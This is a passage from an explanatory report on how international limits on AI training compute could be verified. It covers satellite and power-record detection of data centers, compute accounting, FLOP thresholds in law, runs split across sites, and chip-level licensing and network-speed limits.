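| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of American businesses |

The largest sites are recognizable by their cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters, less than a third of a soccer field. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings with a floor area up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A row of tall towers beside such a small building is therefore unusual enough to investigate. A site with 1,000 H100s instead has the long metal cooling boxes found outside many hospitals and offices. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter container and has no distinctive features. Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures from better angles, but these pictures also show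 only the outside, and a state can close its airspace to the aircraft and drones.

Electricity records are another way to find data centers. Most commercial buildings use much more power at some hours than at others, whereas a data center's load is high and nearly flat around the clock. Utilities can see a flat load of 10 MW, but it may not come from AI. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, which average about 75 MW each. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers of all kinds above 10 MW worldwide, probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Utility records are more useful when combined with satellite images, because a building that looks like an ordinary warehouse but uses as much power as a paper mill is worth inspecting. However, the utility would have to share its records, and the state under suspicion may own the utility.

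These sizes happen to match the hardware limits in two of the treaty proposals. Satellites have a good chance of finding a facility large enough to break the Miotti ban, which starts at 10,000 H100s, or the Aguirre ban, which starts at 100,000. The licensing rules in those plans start at 100 and 1,000 H100s, where outside detection helps little. It is no use for the 16-chip threshold in MIRI's draft, because 16 chips fit in two servers, which use only about 20 kilowatts.

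Newer chips will make the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten's table of sizes is based on H100s. At the efficiency Epoch AI projects for Omaha in 2028, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need less than half as much power. Such a site could then fall below the about 5 to 10 MW at which cooling towers become economical.

### A classifier and its four misses

The evidence for a dividing line at 10 MW comes largely from one test. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier that sorts satellite images by whether they show a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

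Four misses are too few to show that small sites are undetectable. A classifier that found half of them would miss four in a row about once in 16 tries. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the 10 MW figure is based on a single piece of open research, that more effort might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods. For a treaty, false alarms would matter as much as misses. If a classifier wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false leads to check.

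Building such a program takes some machine-learning skill, but the check still belongs with the measurement checks because analysts use the classifier only to choose which images to look at first. They could do the same search by eye, more slowly, and inspectors can settle any case by going in and looking for chips. The check would no longer belong in this group if a treaty treated the program's output as proof of a violation, because each side would then need experts who understood the program's errors and how someone might fool it.

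### What an open search has found

The Epoch AI catalog is the largest public search for AI data centers. It covered 15 percent of frontier AI chips in the figures Koopmanschap and Barten used. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the catalog covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The two figures measure slightly different things. Although the confidence interval is wide, a small research group has evidently located a large share of the total using commercial images and public documents.

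Epoch AI finds data centers mostly by reading company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, then uses satellite images to find the exact building. For instance, it learned about Amazon data centers in Mississippi from *The New York Times*. The researchers searched images of the right county, found freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they had seen the same design in Indiana. They found some data centers by accident, such as Amazon and Microsoft sites they came across while looking for a Meta site in Ohio.

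Epoch AI's catalog is mostly American and generally leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, so some of the missing sites could be found by anyone who looked. Epoch AI also expects to miss obscure data centers, particularly those under 100 MW, which could add up to a lot of computing. Amazon's standard building is more worrying for a verifier because it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on cooling equipment more than any other feature, and Amazon's design makes it hard to see even though the company was not trying to hide anything. Epoch AI thinks such buildings will become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space.

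Even a catalog of every announced data center would provide little information about secret ones. The owners in this survey applied for permits, talked to reporters and often boasted about the size of their data centers, none of which a government would do if it were breaking a treaty.

### Sites that someone is trying to hide

A state can disguise a data center and generate its power off the public grid. Both take money and time, but they weaken the evidence from satellites and utility records. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They say the uncertainty is large because few researchers have studied concealment.

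Such a site matters more when the treaty's training limit is low. At full rated speed, 10,000 H100s would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day, and 100,000 would pass it in under three hours. Under the higher limit in the Miotti and Aguirre proposals, inspectors would have months or years to find the site.

Other technical methods also have limits. Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, but the heavy traffic of a training run stays on the data center's internal network. Sensors can pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions from the equipment, even underground, but only if someone places them near the right building. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion.

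Investigators may have more success looking for the people and purchases that a secret data center involves. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, staff interviews and the work of national intelligence agencies as three separate layers of verification, largely independent of each other and of devices attached to the chips. States could start using all three with little preparation. Financial and customs records can also help, since someone has to buy the chips, and an unusual shipment or payment can reveal them before they are installed. The number of chips left unexplained in the chip count is the number investigators should look for.

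Combining independent methods can make a hidden site much harder to conceal. If satellites, purchase records and human sources each had a 50 percent chance of exposing a site, and their failures were independent, the site would escape all three only one time in eight. But each method's chance falls as sites get smaller, because a small site needs fewer chips, fewer suppliers and fewer employees who might talk. If each method had only a 10 percent chance, at least one would expose the site about 27 percent of the time. These methods are therefore much better at exposing large hidden sites than a few racks in an office building.

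Whistleblower programs have worked well in finance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that their information leads to. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three whistleblowers exposed the misuse of customers' money at the investment bank Merrill Lynch, which led to a $415 million settlement and $83 million in rewards. An engineer at a secret government data center would be in far more danger than a banker, and might have no safe way to contact an inspector. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors regularly interview employees in person, so that employees don't have to initiate contact. Baker and colleagues add that success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

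Intelligence agencies can start by looking for the people doing forbidden research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that they identify individuals and organizations likely to do such work, interview researchers and those close to them, and watch for payments that point to chip rentals or hiring. The paper expects AI research to be harder to detect than past secret weapons programs, because chips and data centers are its only inputs with much of a physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips. Intelligence can also be hard to use as treaty evidence, because an agency may be unable to show other states how it got the information. It would be most useful for telling inspectors which building to ask to enter.

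### How much doubt can a treaty accept?

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a proposal for an American-Chinese agreement from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, mainly through customer records and the size of most data centers. If that share applied to the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's earlier count, about 300,000 would remain hidden. If each ran at the speed of an H100, together they could perform 10^27 FLOP in about 38 days, enough to exceed every training limit in the proposals. The group still considers the gap tolerable for a time, because it calculates that a state with only those chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

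Whether to accept such a calculation is a political decision, and arms control negotiators have faced a similar one. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. These numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, not a seismologist's estimate, and every inspection was also a chance to spy. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

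A flat 10 MW load, like a tremor, may have an innocent cause, and only a visit can confirm what it is. AI negotiators could agree on a yearly number of visits to suspicious buildings, or they could follow the 1963 treaty and limit only what they can detect from outside. With today's methods, that would mean limiting only facilities with roughly 10,000 H100s or more. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would then be legal, and at full rated speed it could pass MIRI's training limit in under twelve days.

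## Can a cap on training compute be checked by arithmetic?

Inspectors learn how much computing a site could do by counting its chips and metering its power. Most of the proposed treaties also cap the total FLOP used to train one model. Nobody can read that total off a finished model, so inspectors have to calculate it. The calculation is short, but it is harder to get trustworthy inputs and to agree on which operations to count.

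### Two ways to calculate the total

The European Commission (2025) described the two standard methods in an annex to its guidelines for developers of general-purpose AI models. One method starts from the model:

*training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Parameters are effectively the same as weights. Tokens are the pieces of text the model reads, usually a short word or part of a longer one. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, because the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

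The formula works for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token, putting the larger number into the formula overstates training compute fifteenfold. The token count can also mislead when a model trains on the same data repeatedly. Another model in the annex went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so the right figure is about 10 trillion. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* lists complex architectures as a difficulty and points to a need for standard methods.

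The other method starts from the hardware:

*training FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization*

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. It is always below 100 percent, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. In the Commission's example, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. At a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 50 percent, that is about 10^23 FLOP.

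Inspectors can check the number of chips against the registry and the hours of use against a power meter. Peak speed is published, but it depends on the precision of the numbers the chip uses. The usual figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for an H100 is for 16-bit numbers, and the chip is twice as fast with 8-bit ones. Utilization is the least certain factor. Baker and colleagues put it between below 1 percent and around 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the engineering, although large training runs commonly reach about 50 percent.

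Because the two methods use different evidence, inspectors can compare their results. One of the Commission's own examples, a language model with 1 billion parameters trained for 370,000 H100-hours, would fail this comparison. The hardware method gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. To get the same total from the first formula, the model would have needed about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other model in the annex. Perhaps utilization was far below the assumed 50 percent, or the chip-hours included other work. The annex doesn't explain the gap, and an inspector who found one like it under a treaty would have to ask for an explanation.

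The Commission lets developers use any method they believe to be accurate within 30 percent. A developer who reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP might therefore have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the EU's threshold of 10^25. This uncertainty matters little for a rule that triggers safety paperwork, but a treaty that bans runs above a limit would have to decide how to treat a run whose error range crosses it, for instance by counting the top of the range.

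### How long does a site need to reach a limit?

The hardware formula can also be used to calculate how long a site would need to reach a limit. Sixteen H100s at 10^15 FLOP/s each and 40 percent utilization perform 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so they need about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, to reach 10^22 FLOP. The table applies the same arithmetic to larger sites and higher limits.

| H100 chips | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
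|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

These are realistic times. A cautious inspector would use the shortest possible times, which assume perfect utilization and 8-bit numbers and are one-fifth as long. Even then, 16 H100s would need about a year to reach 10^24 FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the full text of MIRI's draft treaty, gives about one week for 10^22 FLOP on 16 H100s. That estimate is consistent with either 16-bit numbers at full utilization or 8-bit numbers at half utilization.

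A run that takes many years is also not worth starting. In Rahman's model (*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, 2026), a shorter run that starts later with better chips, better methods and more money outperforms a long one. At today's pace of improvement, the longest sensible run is about four and a half months. Rahman expects this to rise to about two years under a treaty that slowed progress.

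A limit on capacity caps the training compute a site can have used, without relying on the operator's logs. Inspectors who have counted 16 chips and sealed the cabinets know that the site cannot have trained a 10^24 FLOP model last month. The Miotti plan gets a similar benefit at a much larger scale. Its largest legal facility would need three years to break the training ban at full rated speed, and eight years at 40 percent utilization.

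The ceiling on a site's total compute cannot show compliance when the site can easily exceed the training limit. In a year, 10,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. That could be one run of 10^26 FLOP, more than a hundred separate runs of 10^24, or a year of answering chatbot users. Inspectors cannot distinguish these uses from chip counts and power readings, so to enforce a cap of 10^24 FLOP per run, they need evidence of what every chip-hour was for.

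### Compute accounting

Baker and colleagues call their answer compute accounting. The verifier works out how much computing a site's chips did, adds up the work the operator has declared, and checks that the second figure explains nearly all of the first. In their simplest version, the verifier counts the hours that chips were active, for example with electricity meters on each server. Cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour. The verifier then converts the declared work into the same unit:

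*chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilization)*

Suppose a site runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, which is 7.2 million chip-hours, and the operator declares one training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP. At 40 percent utilization, that run accounts for about 3.5 million chip-hours. The other 3.7 million would be enough for a secret run of about the same size. But the operator may say that chips often broke down and utilization was only 19 percent, in which case the declared run would account for all the chip-hours, and inspectors could not tell from arithmetic alone whether that was true.

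Baker and colleagues therefore want the verifier to assume that the operator worked efficiently. An operator then gains nothing by understating utilization, but an honest operator with mediocre engineers may fail the check. If the verifier assumes 50 percent utilization and the site achieved 40 percent, a fifth of its chip-hours will look unexplained even if it declared everything. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such operators technical help to reach the assumed level, possibly for a fee, since better efficiency would lower their power bills.

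That error matters a great deal when the cap is low. At the site with 10,000 H100s, a fifth of a month's computing is about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the limit in MIRI's draft. A run of 10^24 FLOP would be less than 1 percent of the site's yearly computing, and no estimate of utilization is likely to be that accurate. A cap of 10^27 FLOP is about eight times the site's yearly output, so even a rough account would be enough to check it. Compute accounting can therefore support a high cap at a large site, but a low cap needs either small sites or much closer checks on the work itself.

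Parties could also disagree about whether to count repeated operations. During training, a chip has to keep many intermediate results, called activations, until it adjusts the parameters. To save memory, developers often discard some of them and recalculate them later. Engineers distinguish between model FLOP, which exclude these repeats, and hardware FLOP, which include them. If a chip recalculates all the activations, it performs about 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6. A run of 9 × 10^23 model FLOP would then take 1.2 × 10^24 hardware FLOP, so it would be legal under a 10^24 limit only if the limit applied to model FLOP.

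Another version of compute accounting estimates hardware FLOP from the power the chips draw. The verifier then has to limit how many hardware FLOP an operator may claim for each model FLOP, or the operator could pass off a hidden run as repeated calculations. This version works better for inference, which normally has no repeated calculations. Converting power to FLOP is also uncertain, because a chip's efficiency depends on its clock speed, its temperature, the number format and how often it fetches data from memory. A third version compares each job's power use and data traffic with the pattern expected from the declared work. Making this comparison takes some machine-learning expertise.

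In all three versions, an operator could make the account balance by inventing work. Baker and colleagues list several ways to do this, such as claiming to have run the same job twice, submitting code full of calculations that the chips never performed, or declaring inference whose answers the operator could predict with less compute. To catch invented work, the verifier can look for duplicates, examine the code and rerun samples of the declared work. Useless calculations in the code are probably the hardest to detect. Some jobs on AI chips, such as physics simulations, are not AI and need their own checks. The account covers only the chips that inspectors know about.

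Under the sorting test, counting chip-hours is a measurement check, but deciding whether the declared work explains those hours is a workload check. Baker and colleagues note that a cap on how much computing power each party may own avoids the workload check. The verifier needs only a declaration of the chips and a search for undeclared ones, because the cap applies however the owner uses the chips.

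### Thresholds already in law

Several governments have written training totals into law, though none of these thresholds bans anything.

| Rule | Threshold | What happens above it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of high-impact capabilities; safety evaluations and adversarial testing | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Transparency and incident reporting; no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | In force |
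| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report to the government, including on cybersecurity | Rescinded in January 2025 after about 15 months |

These rules show that lawmakers can write a FLOP threshold and that companies can work with one. They are weaker evidence that compliance can be verified, because each relies mainly on the developer to calculate its own compute. The EU expects developers to document their assumptions and give its AI Office their best estimate. Under its guidelines, the Commission can request information, evaluate models and, from August 2026, impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. SB 53's penalties go up to $1 million. A company has reason to fear such penalties, but a government hiding its own project would not report it.

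The American order's lower threshold for biology also required more than arithmetic, because somebody had to check what a model was trained on to know whether 10^23 or 10^26 applied. A treaty with special limits for certain kinds of model would need inspectors to examine training data as well as count chip-hours.

### Which operations count?

A training total means little until the parties agree on which compute it includes. Modern development involves much more than one long training run on text, and developers can shift work into whatever a treaty leaves out. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting nearly all the compute a developer uses to produce the final system. The Commission also generally aims to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but it allows more exceptions.

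| Activity | Commission's guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Does not count | Does not count, except perhaps the developer's own recent releases |
| Training a "teacher" model for distillation | Does not count | Counts, unless the teacher was already openly available |
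| Recalculating activations | Does not count | Counts |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | Does not count if only people learn from it | Discarded branches count; basic research is a gray area |
| Safety testing | Does not count | Does not count if its only purpose is to reduce risk |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model produces for use in training. The Commission gives the example of a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, and says the compute used to generate all 100 should count. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. If the same model does both and the samples are equally long, generating the 100 samples takes more than three times as much compute as training on the ten. A developer who counted only the training would therefore report less than a quarter of the total.

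Reinforcement learning raises the same question. A model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. Most of the compute may go into the attempts, which are a form of inference. MIRI's draft includes reinforcement learning in its definition of a training run, so its negotiators would have to say whether the attempts count. The attempts probably should count under the Commission's reasoning about discarded samples, although the Commission excludes the compute used to train a separate scoring model. Inspectors would also need a workload check to distinguish attempts made for training from answers to ordinary users.

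The most open dispute is over distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a more capable teacher. The student can gain much of the teacher's ability with relatively little compute. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that drew partly on the more powerful DeepSeek-R1. Its widely quoted budget of $6 million left out the cost of training R1. They regard an accounting standard that ignores the teacher as highly limited. The Commission's draft guidelines, by their reading, counted the teacher's compute, but the final guidelines of July 2025 do not.

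Under a treaty, the exception would matter most for old models. A developer could not lawfully train a new teacher above the limit, but dozens of models above 10^24 FLOP already exist, and anyone can download some of them. Adding the teacher's compute to every student's total would make almost any distillation from those models illegal, while leaving it out would let developers pass on abilities they could no longer create from scratch. MIRI's draft also includes a list of approved techniques for all training above 10^22 FLOP. Its technical body could keep distillation off the list, but inspectors would then have to read the training code.

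Fine-tuning, a form of post-training, also needs its own rule. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model may take on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. MIRI's draft treaty sets a fixed post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP for models that predate the treaty. Meta's open model Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the EU threshold for modifying it would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than a hundred times MIRI's limit. The EU rule determines who is responsible for a modified model, while MIRI's limit is meant to keep old models from getting much better. A fixed limit is also easier to check, because an inspector does not need to know how much compute the original model took.

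The exemption for safety work is harder to reduce to numbers. Casper and colleagues do not want a treaty or law to discourage developers from testing their models or training them to refuse criminal requests. But they admit that work that makes a model safer can't be cleanly separated from work that makes it more capable, and that companies may present one as the other. They would require a written justification that auditors can examine. Auditors would have to judge capabilities to decide whether the justification is sound, so a treaty meant to rely on arithmetic would do better to count the compute used for safety training toward the limit and set the limit a little higher.

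Parties also have to agree on how to count operations in different number formats. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. MIRI's draft uses either the number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Under either rule, switching to 8-bit numbers doesn't lower a developer's count.

Inspectors will need two records of compute, one for each model and one for each site. The model's total determines whether it breaks the cap, and may leave out repeated calculations or include work done years earlier by another company. The site's record must account for every chip-hour, including those spent on repeated calculations, safety tests and failed experiments. Casper and colleagues propose a report that lists each activity, its purpose, any exemption and the calculation behind its total. If the report also named the site and dates, inspectors could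 match each entry to the chip-hours used there.

### Runs split across sites or owners

A developer can also try to stay below a limit by dividing a training run into pieces. The simplest way is for one company to train a model to just under the limit, and then for another account, company or country to continue training from its weights.

To deal with this, the total has to include all the compute used to produce the weights, whoever owned them. The Commission's guidelines already require this in part. When a developer starts from existing weights or merges several models, the new total includes the compute used to produce those weights. Casper and colleagues would treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer. They suggest exempting openly available models, except those the same developer released in roughly the previous six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-trained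 model and then resume training it with a total of zero.

The pieces can also run at the same time. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way for cloud companies to catch both kinds of splitting. Each company records every large job's total compute, its speed and how fast its machines exchange data. A job that exceeds the screening level for any of these three measures counts as possible training. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the screening level for compute might be 10^24 FLOP, so that smaller pieces still show up. A program then adds together a customer's successive jobs, and any simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data. If the combined job is too large or too fast, inspectors look more closely.

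A customer can disguise a job by adding fake activity, but Seferis and Fist point out that this never reduces the computing the job needs. They accept false alarms in order to miss fewer training runs. The only case they identify where detection fails is training split into parts that exchange almost no data, such as separate experts that the developer later combines into one model.

Their method depends on cloud companies knowing who their customers are and sharing records with each other or with a regulator. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) finds that split runs are relatively easy to detect within one company but much harder to detect across several. It adds that a well-chosen threshold could force a developer to use more than ten providers. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten are capable of frontier training, in which case the developer could not find enough. The identity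 checks are the weak point against a state. A government could set up front companies, as Huawei allegedly did to obtain chips, or order its own cloud companies to leave jobs out of their reports.

Someone who owns the chips does not need a cloud company. Ordinary training on many machines requires extremely fast links, because the machines share their results after every step. In low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps before averaging its changes with the others. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that such methods make training runs split across sites significantly more feasible, but that it is uncertain how likely anyone is to try one.

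Rahman, who works at MIRI, tested his own organization's draft treaty against this method. He simulated a developer with about two years, an ordinary 100-megabit internet connection and sites each no faster than 16 H100s, the most the draft allows without monitoring.

| Training total | Sites | Chips | Hardware cost | Ordinary run that would give an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 32 H100s | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
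| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | 544 GH200s | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | about 75,000 H100s | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

A developer could break the draft's ban on training with just two unmonitored sites. This would also break its hardware rules, which treat chips as one cluster if they work together over a network, wherever they are. But inspectors would first have to find both sites and show that they were connected. Rahman's sites need less than 40 megabits per second, which household internet can provide, and the traffic would be encrypted. Seferis and Fist expect the regular exchanges between sites to stand out, whereas Rahman thinks a developer could disguise them by varying their timing and routing them through other servers. Cloud companies that can see both ends of the exchange have a fair chance of noticing it, but inspectors who don't know where the sites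 are have very little chance.

The larger figures in the table are uncertain. Rahman based the simulation mainly on experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and no more than 16 copies, but some of its scenarios involve thousands of sites. The largest published run of this kind that he cites, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about half of the limit in MIRI's draft, so the two-site case requires little extrapolation. The last column also shows that a developer who used 10^26 FLOP in a split run would get a model that an ordinary run could match with about a fifth of that.

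Limiting memory as well as speed would help somewhat. MIRI's draft also requires monitoring for any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Sixteen GH200s, which are related Nvidia chips, have 2,304 gigabytes, so the 34 sites in the second row would have to be declared. But Rahman calculates that 23 sites with 16 H100s each could also reach 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of about $19 million, if they had 300-megabit connections. The model would be smaller and less well proportioned for the amount of compute.

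Rahman considers capping internet speeds unworkable and monitoring traffic unpromising. He puts more faith in chip registries, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. A registry works particularly well against large split runs because they need more chips than ordinary ones. Inspectors with good production records should notice if 75,000 H100s are missing, but would probably not notice if 32 are.

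## What can chips and their network links enforce by themselves?

Inspectors who estimate a site's computing from outside have to assume a utilization rate, and if the rate is wrong, they can miss a whole training run. A chip that counted its own operations would make that assumption unnecessary. Engineers have also proposed chips that stop working without a current license, and network links that are too slow for training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 ways of controlling AI through its hardware and rates how close each is to use.

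### Counting operations on the chip

An H100 already has counters for its floating-point operations, memory use and data traffic. Nvidia designed them for debugging, and software can reach them through the chip's firmware, the low-level code that runs a device. Ansari considers them adequate for domestic rules that cloud companies are willing to follow, but the weakest option against a determined cheater. A stronger design by the researcher James Petrie would spread 10,000 small security circuits across the chip. Each would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use less than 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects that each circuit would have to be larger to resist physical attack.

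Thousands of chips may train a model together, so their counts have to be combined to get the model's total. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this with signed receipts. Whenever a chip passes on a result, it attaches a receipt for the operations used to produce that result. The next chip adds its own operations and signs a new receipt. At the end, the developer can prove that training used less than, say, 10^24 FLOP without revealing the exact figure or how the training worked.

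If receipts cover everything a site's chips did, including idle time, compute accounting can also use a measured figure instead of an assumed one. The count could still miss other computing if a developer brings in its output disguised as training data. Petrie and colleagues think engineers can probably solve that problem, but nobody has done so yet. The count also leaves out work done on chips without meters.

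### Licenses that expire

An off-switch that waits for a "stop" signal is easy to defeat, because the chip's owner can block the signal. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a license that expires. The chip generates a random number, and the licensing body signs it together with an expiry date or a limit on the number of operations. The chip checks the signature against a key built into its circuits and runs until the license runs out. Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot reuse an old license.

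An allowance limits how much computation a cheater can do before the next renewal. At 40 percent utilization, an H100 takes about 29 days to perform 10^21 FLOP. If the licensing body gave 500 chips allowances of that size, the chips could together perform at most 5 × 10^23 FLOP before needing new ones, which is half the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Smaller allowances would stop a cheater sooner, but any delay in renewing them would also interrupt lawful work.

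An expired license can slow a chip instead of turning it off completely. In one proposal that Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip runs at 1 percent of its normal performance. Intel already sells a similar service that unlocks features built into its processors.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight treaty proposals, of which four include kill switches and three include licenses that chips can check offline. One of the four with kill switches, MIRI's draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would let the treaty's executive council remotely disable chips when the council could not verify compliance.

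A chip checks a license by verifying its signature, which takes only arithmetic, but deciding whether to renew the license may take more. If renewal depends on the chip still being at its registered address, inspectors only have to find it there. If the chip must not have been used to train a model, they have to check its workloads. If the owner must show that its models are safe, someone has to judge what those models can do.

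### Secure processors with changeable rules

Petrie and colleagues' main proposal combines metering, licensing and other rules in one device, which they call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A small "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read all the data and instructions going in and out. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both. If someone tries to open it, the device erases its secret keys and can also blow tiny fuses that ruin the AI chip.

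The parties could change the rules by updating the guarantee processor's firmware. For example, they could lower a training limit without replacing any chips. To prevent owners from ignoring updates, the device could stop working unless it received one every three months or so.

States can have the device only produce evidence that the owner may show to others, or they can have it block forbidden work. Petrie and colleagues also describe a middle option, in which an owner locks its own chips into a set of rules for a fixed period and other states can verify this. Two rivals could each commit on condition that the other did the same.

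The AI expertise the device requires depends on the rule. Adding up FLOP requires none once the program exists. Enforcing a rule against certain training methods requires experts to work out how those methods appear in the chip's data. The device could also run capability tests during training and stop the training if the model scored too high. This would require tests that a developer could not train the model to fail on purpose, which Petrie and colleagues call a very difficult open problem.

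Chips would also be unable to distinguish some violations from lawful use. A model searching for security flaws does the same calculations whether its user wants to repair or exploit them. A developer might train several specialized models, each below the limit, and combine them elsewhere into a larger system. Regulators could look for many similar runs at once, but they would need information from outside the chip.

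The researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple originally proposed that chips enforce the rules so reliably that no authority would need to know where the chips were. Petrie and colleagues came to regard this as infeasible, at least for early versions. They expect inspectors to visit the devices occasionally, so even the most ambitious chip mechanism still needs people to count chips and keep a registry of their owners and locations.

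### Limiting the links between racks

Inspectors can rely on a limit on link speed without knowing what the chips are calculating. In ordinary training, groups of chips share results after every step. These results are mainly gradients, which are proposed changes to the model's weights and are about as large as the model itself. The text that chatbots send and receive is tiny by comparison, so a slow link can block the exchange of gradients while leaving chatbots almost unaffected.

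Suppose a treaty limits each rack to 10 megabytes per second (MB/s). An update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte per parameter, is a million megabytes, so sending it takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. If a training step normally takes ten seconds, the limit makes training about 10,000 times slower. For inference, Scher and Thiergart calculate that 128 H100s running Llama 3.1-405B need to receive about 0.085 MB/s of text, less than 1 percent of the limit. Training the same model on those chips took about 131,000 MB/s in each direction.

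Scher and Thiergart suggest an even lower limit, 1 megabit per second for each group of 128 chips, or one-eightieth of 10 MB/s. The chips within a group could still exchange data at full speed. Operators could retrofit the limit to installed chips by changing the network equipment, and inspectors could check it with visits and cameras without seeing any code, weights or data. Inspectors would also have to rule out hidden radio links, perhaps by enclosing each group in a metal cage that blocks signals. Scher and Thiergart think the equipment could be ready in less than two years.

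The limit also slows some legitimate work. At 1 megabit per second, loading Llama 3.1-405B into a group's memory would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a switch that briefly restores full speed, for instance once every 48 hours. Someone would have to make sure only approved models went through during that time. Images and video are much larger than text, so some groups might have to produce only text while inspectors watched the other groups more closely. Even with the limit, chips could still generate text for use as training data elsewhere.

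### What low-communication training does to the limit

The 10,000-fold slowdown is calculated for racks that exchange a full update after every step. With low-communication methods such as DiLoCo, racks exchange updates less often, and developers can also compress the updates. According to Rahman, the developers of Covenant-72B compressed its updates 146-fold with almost no loss of quality.

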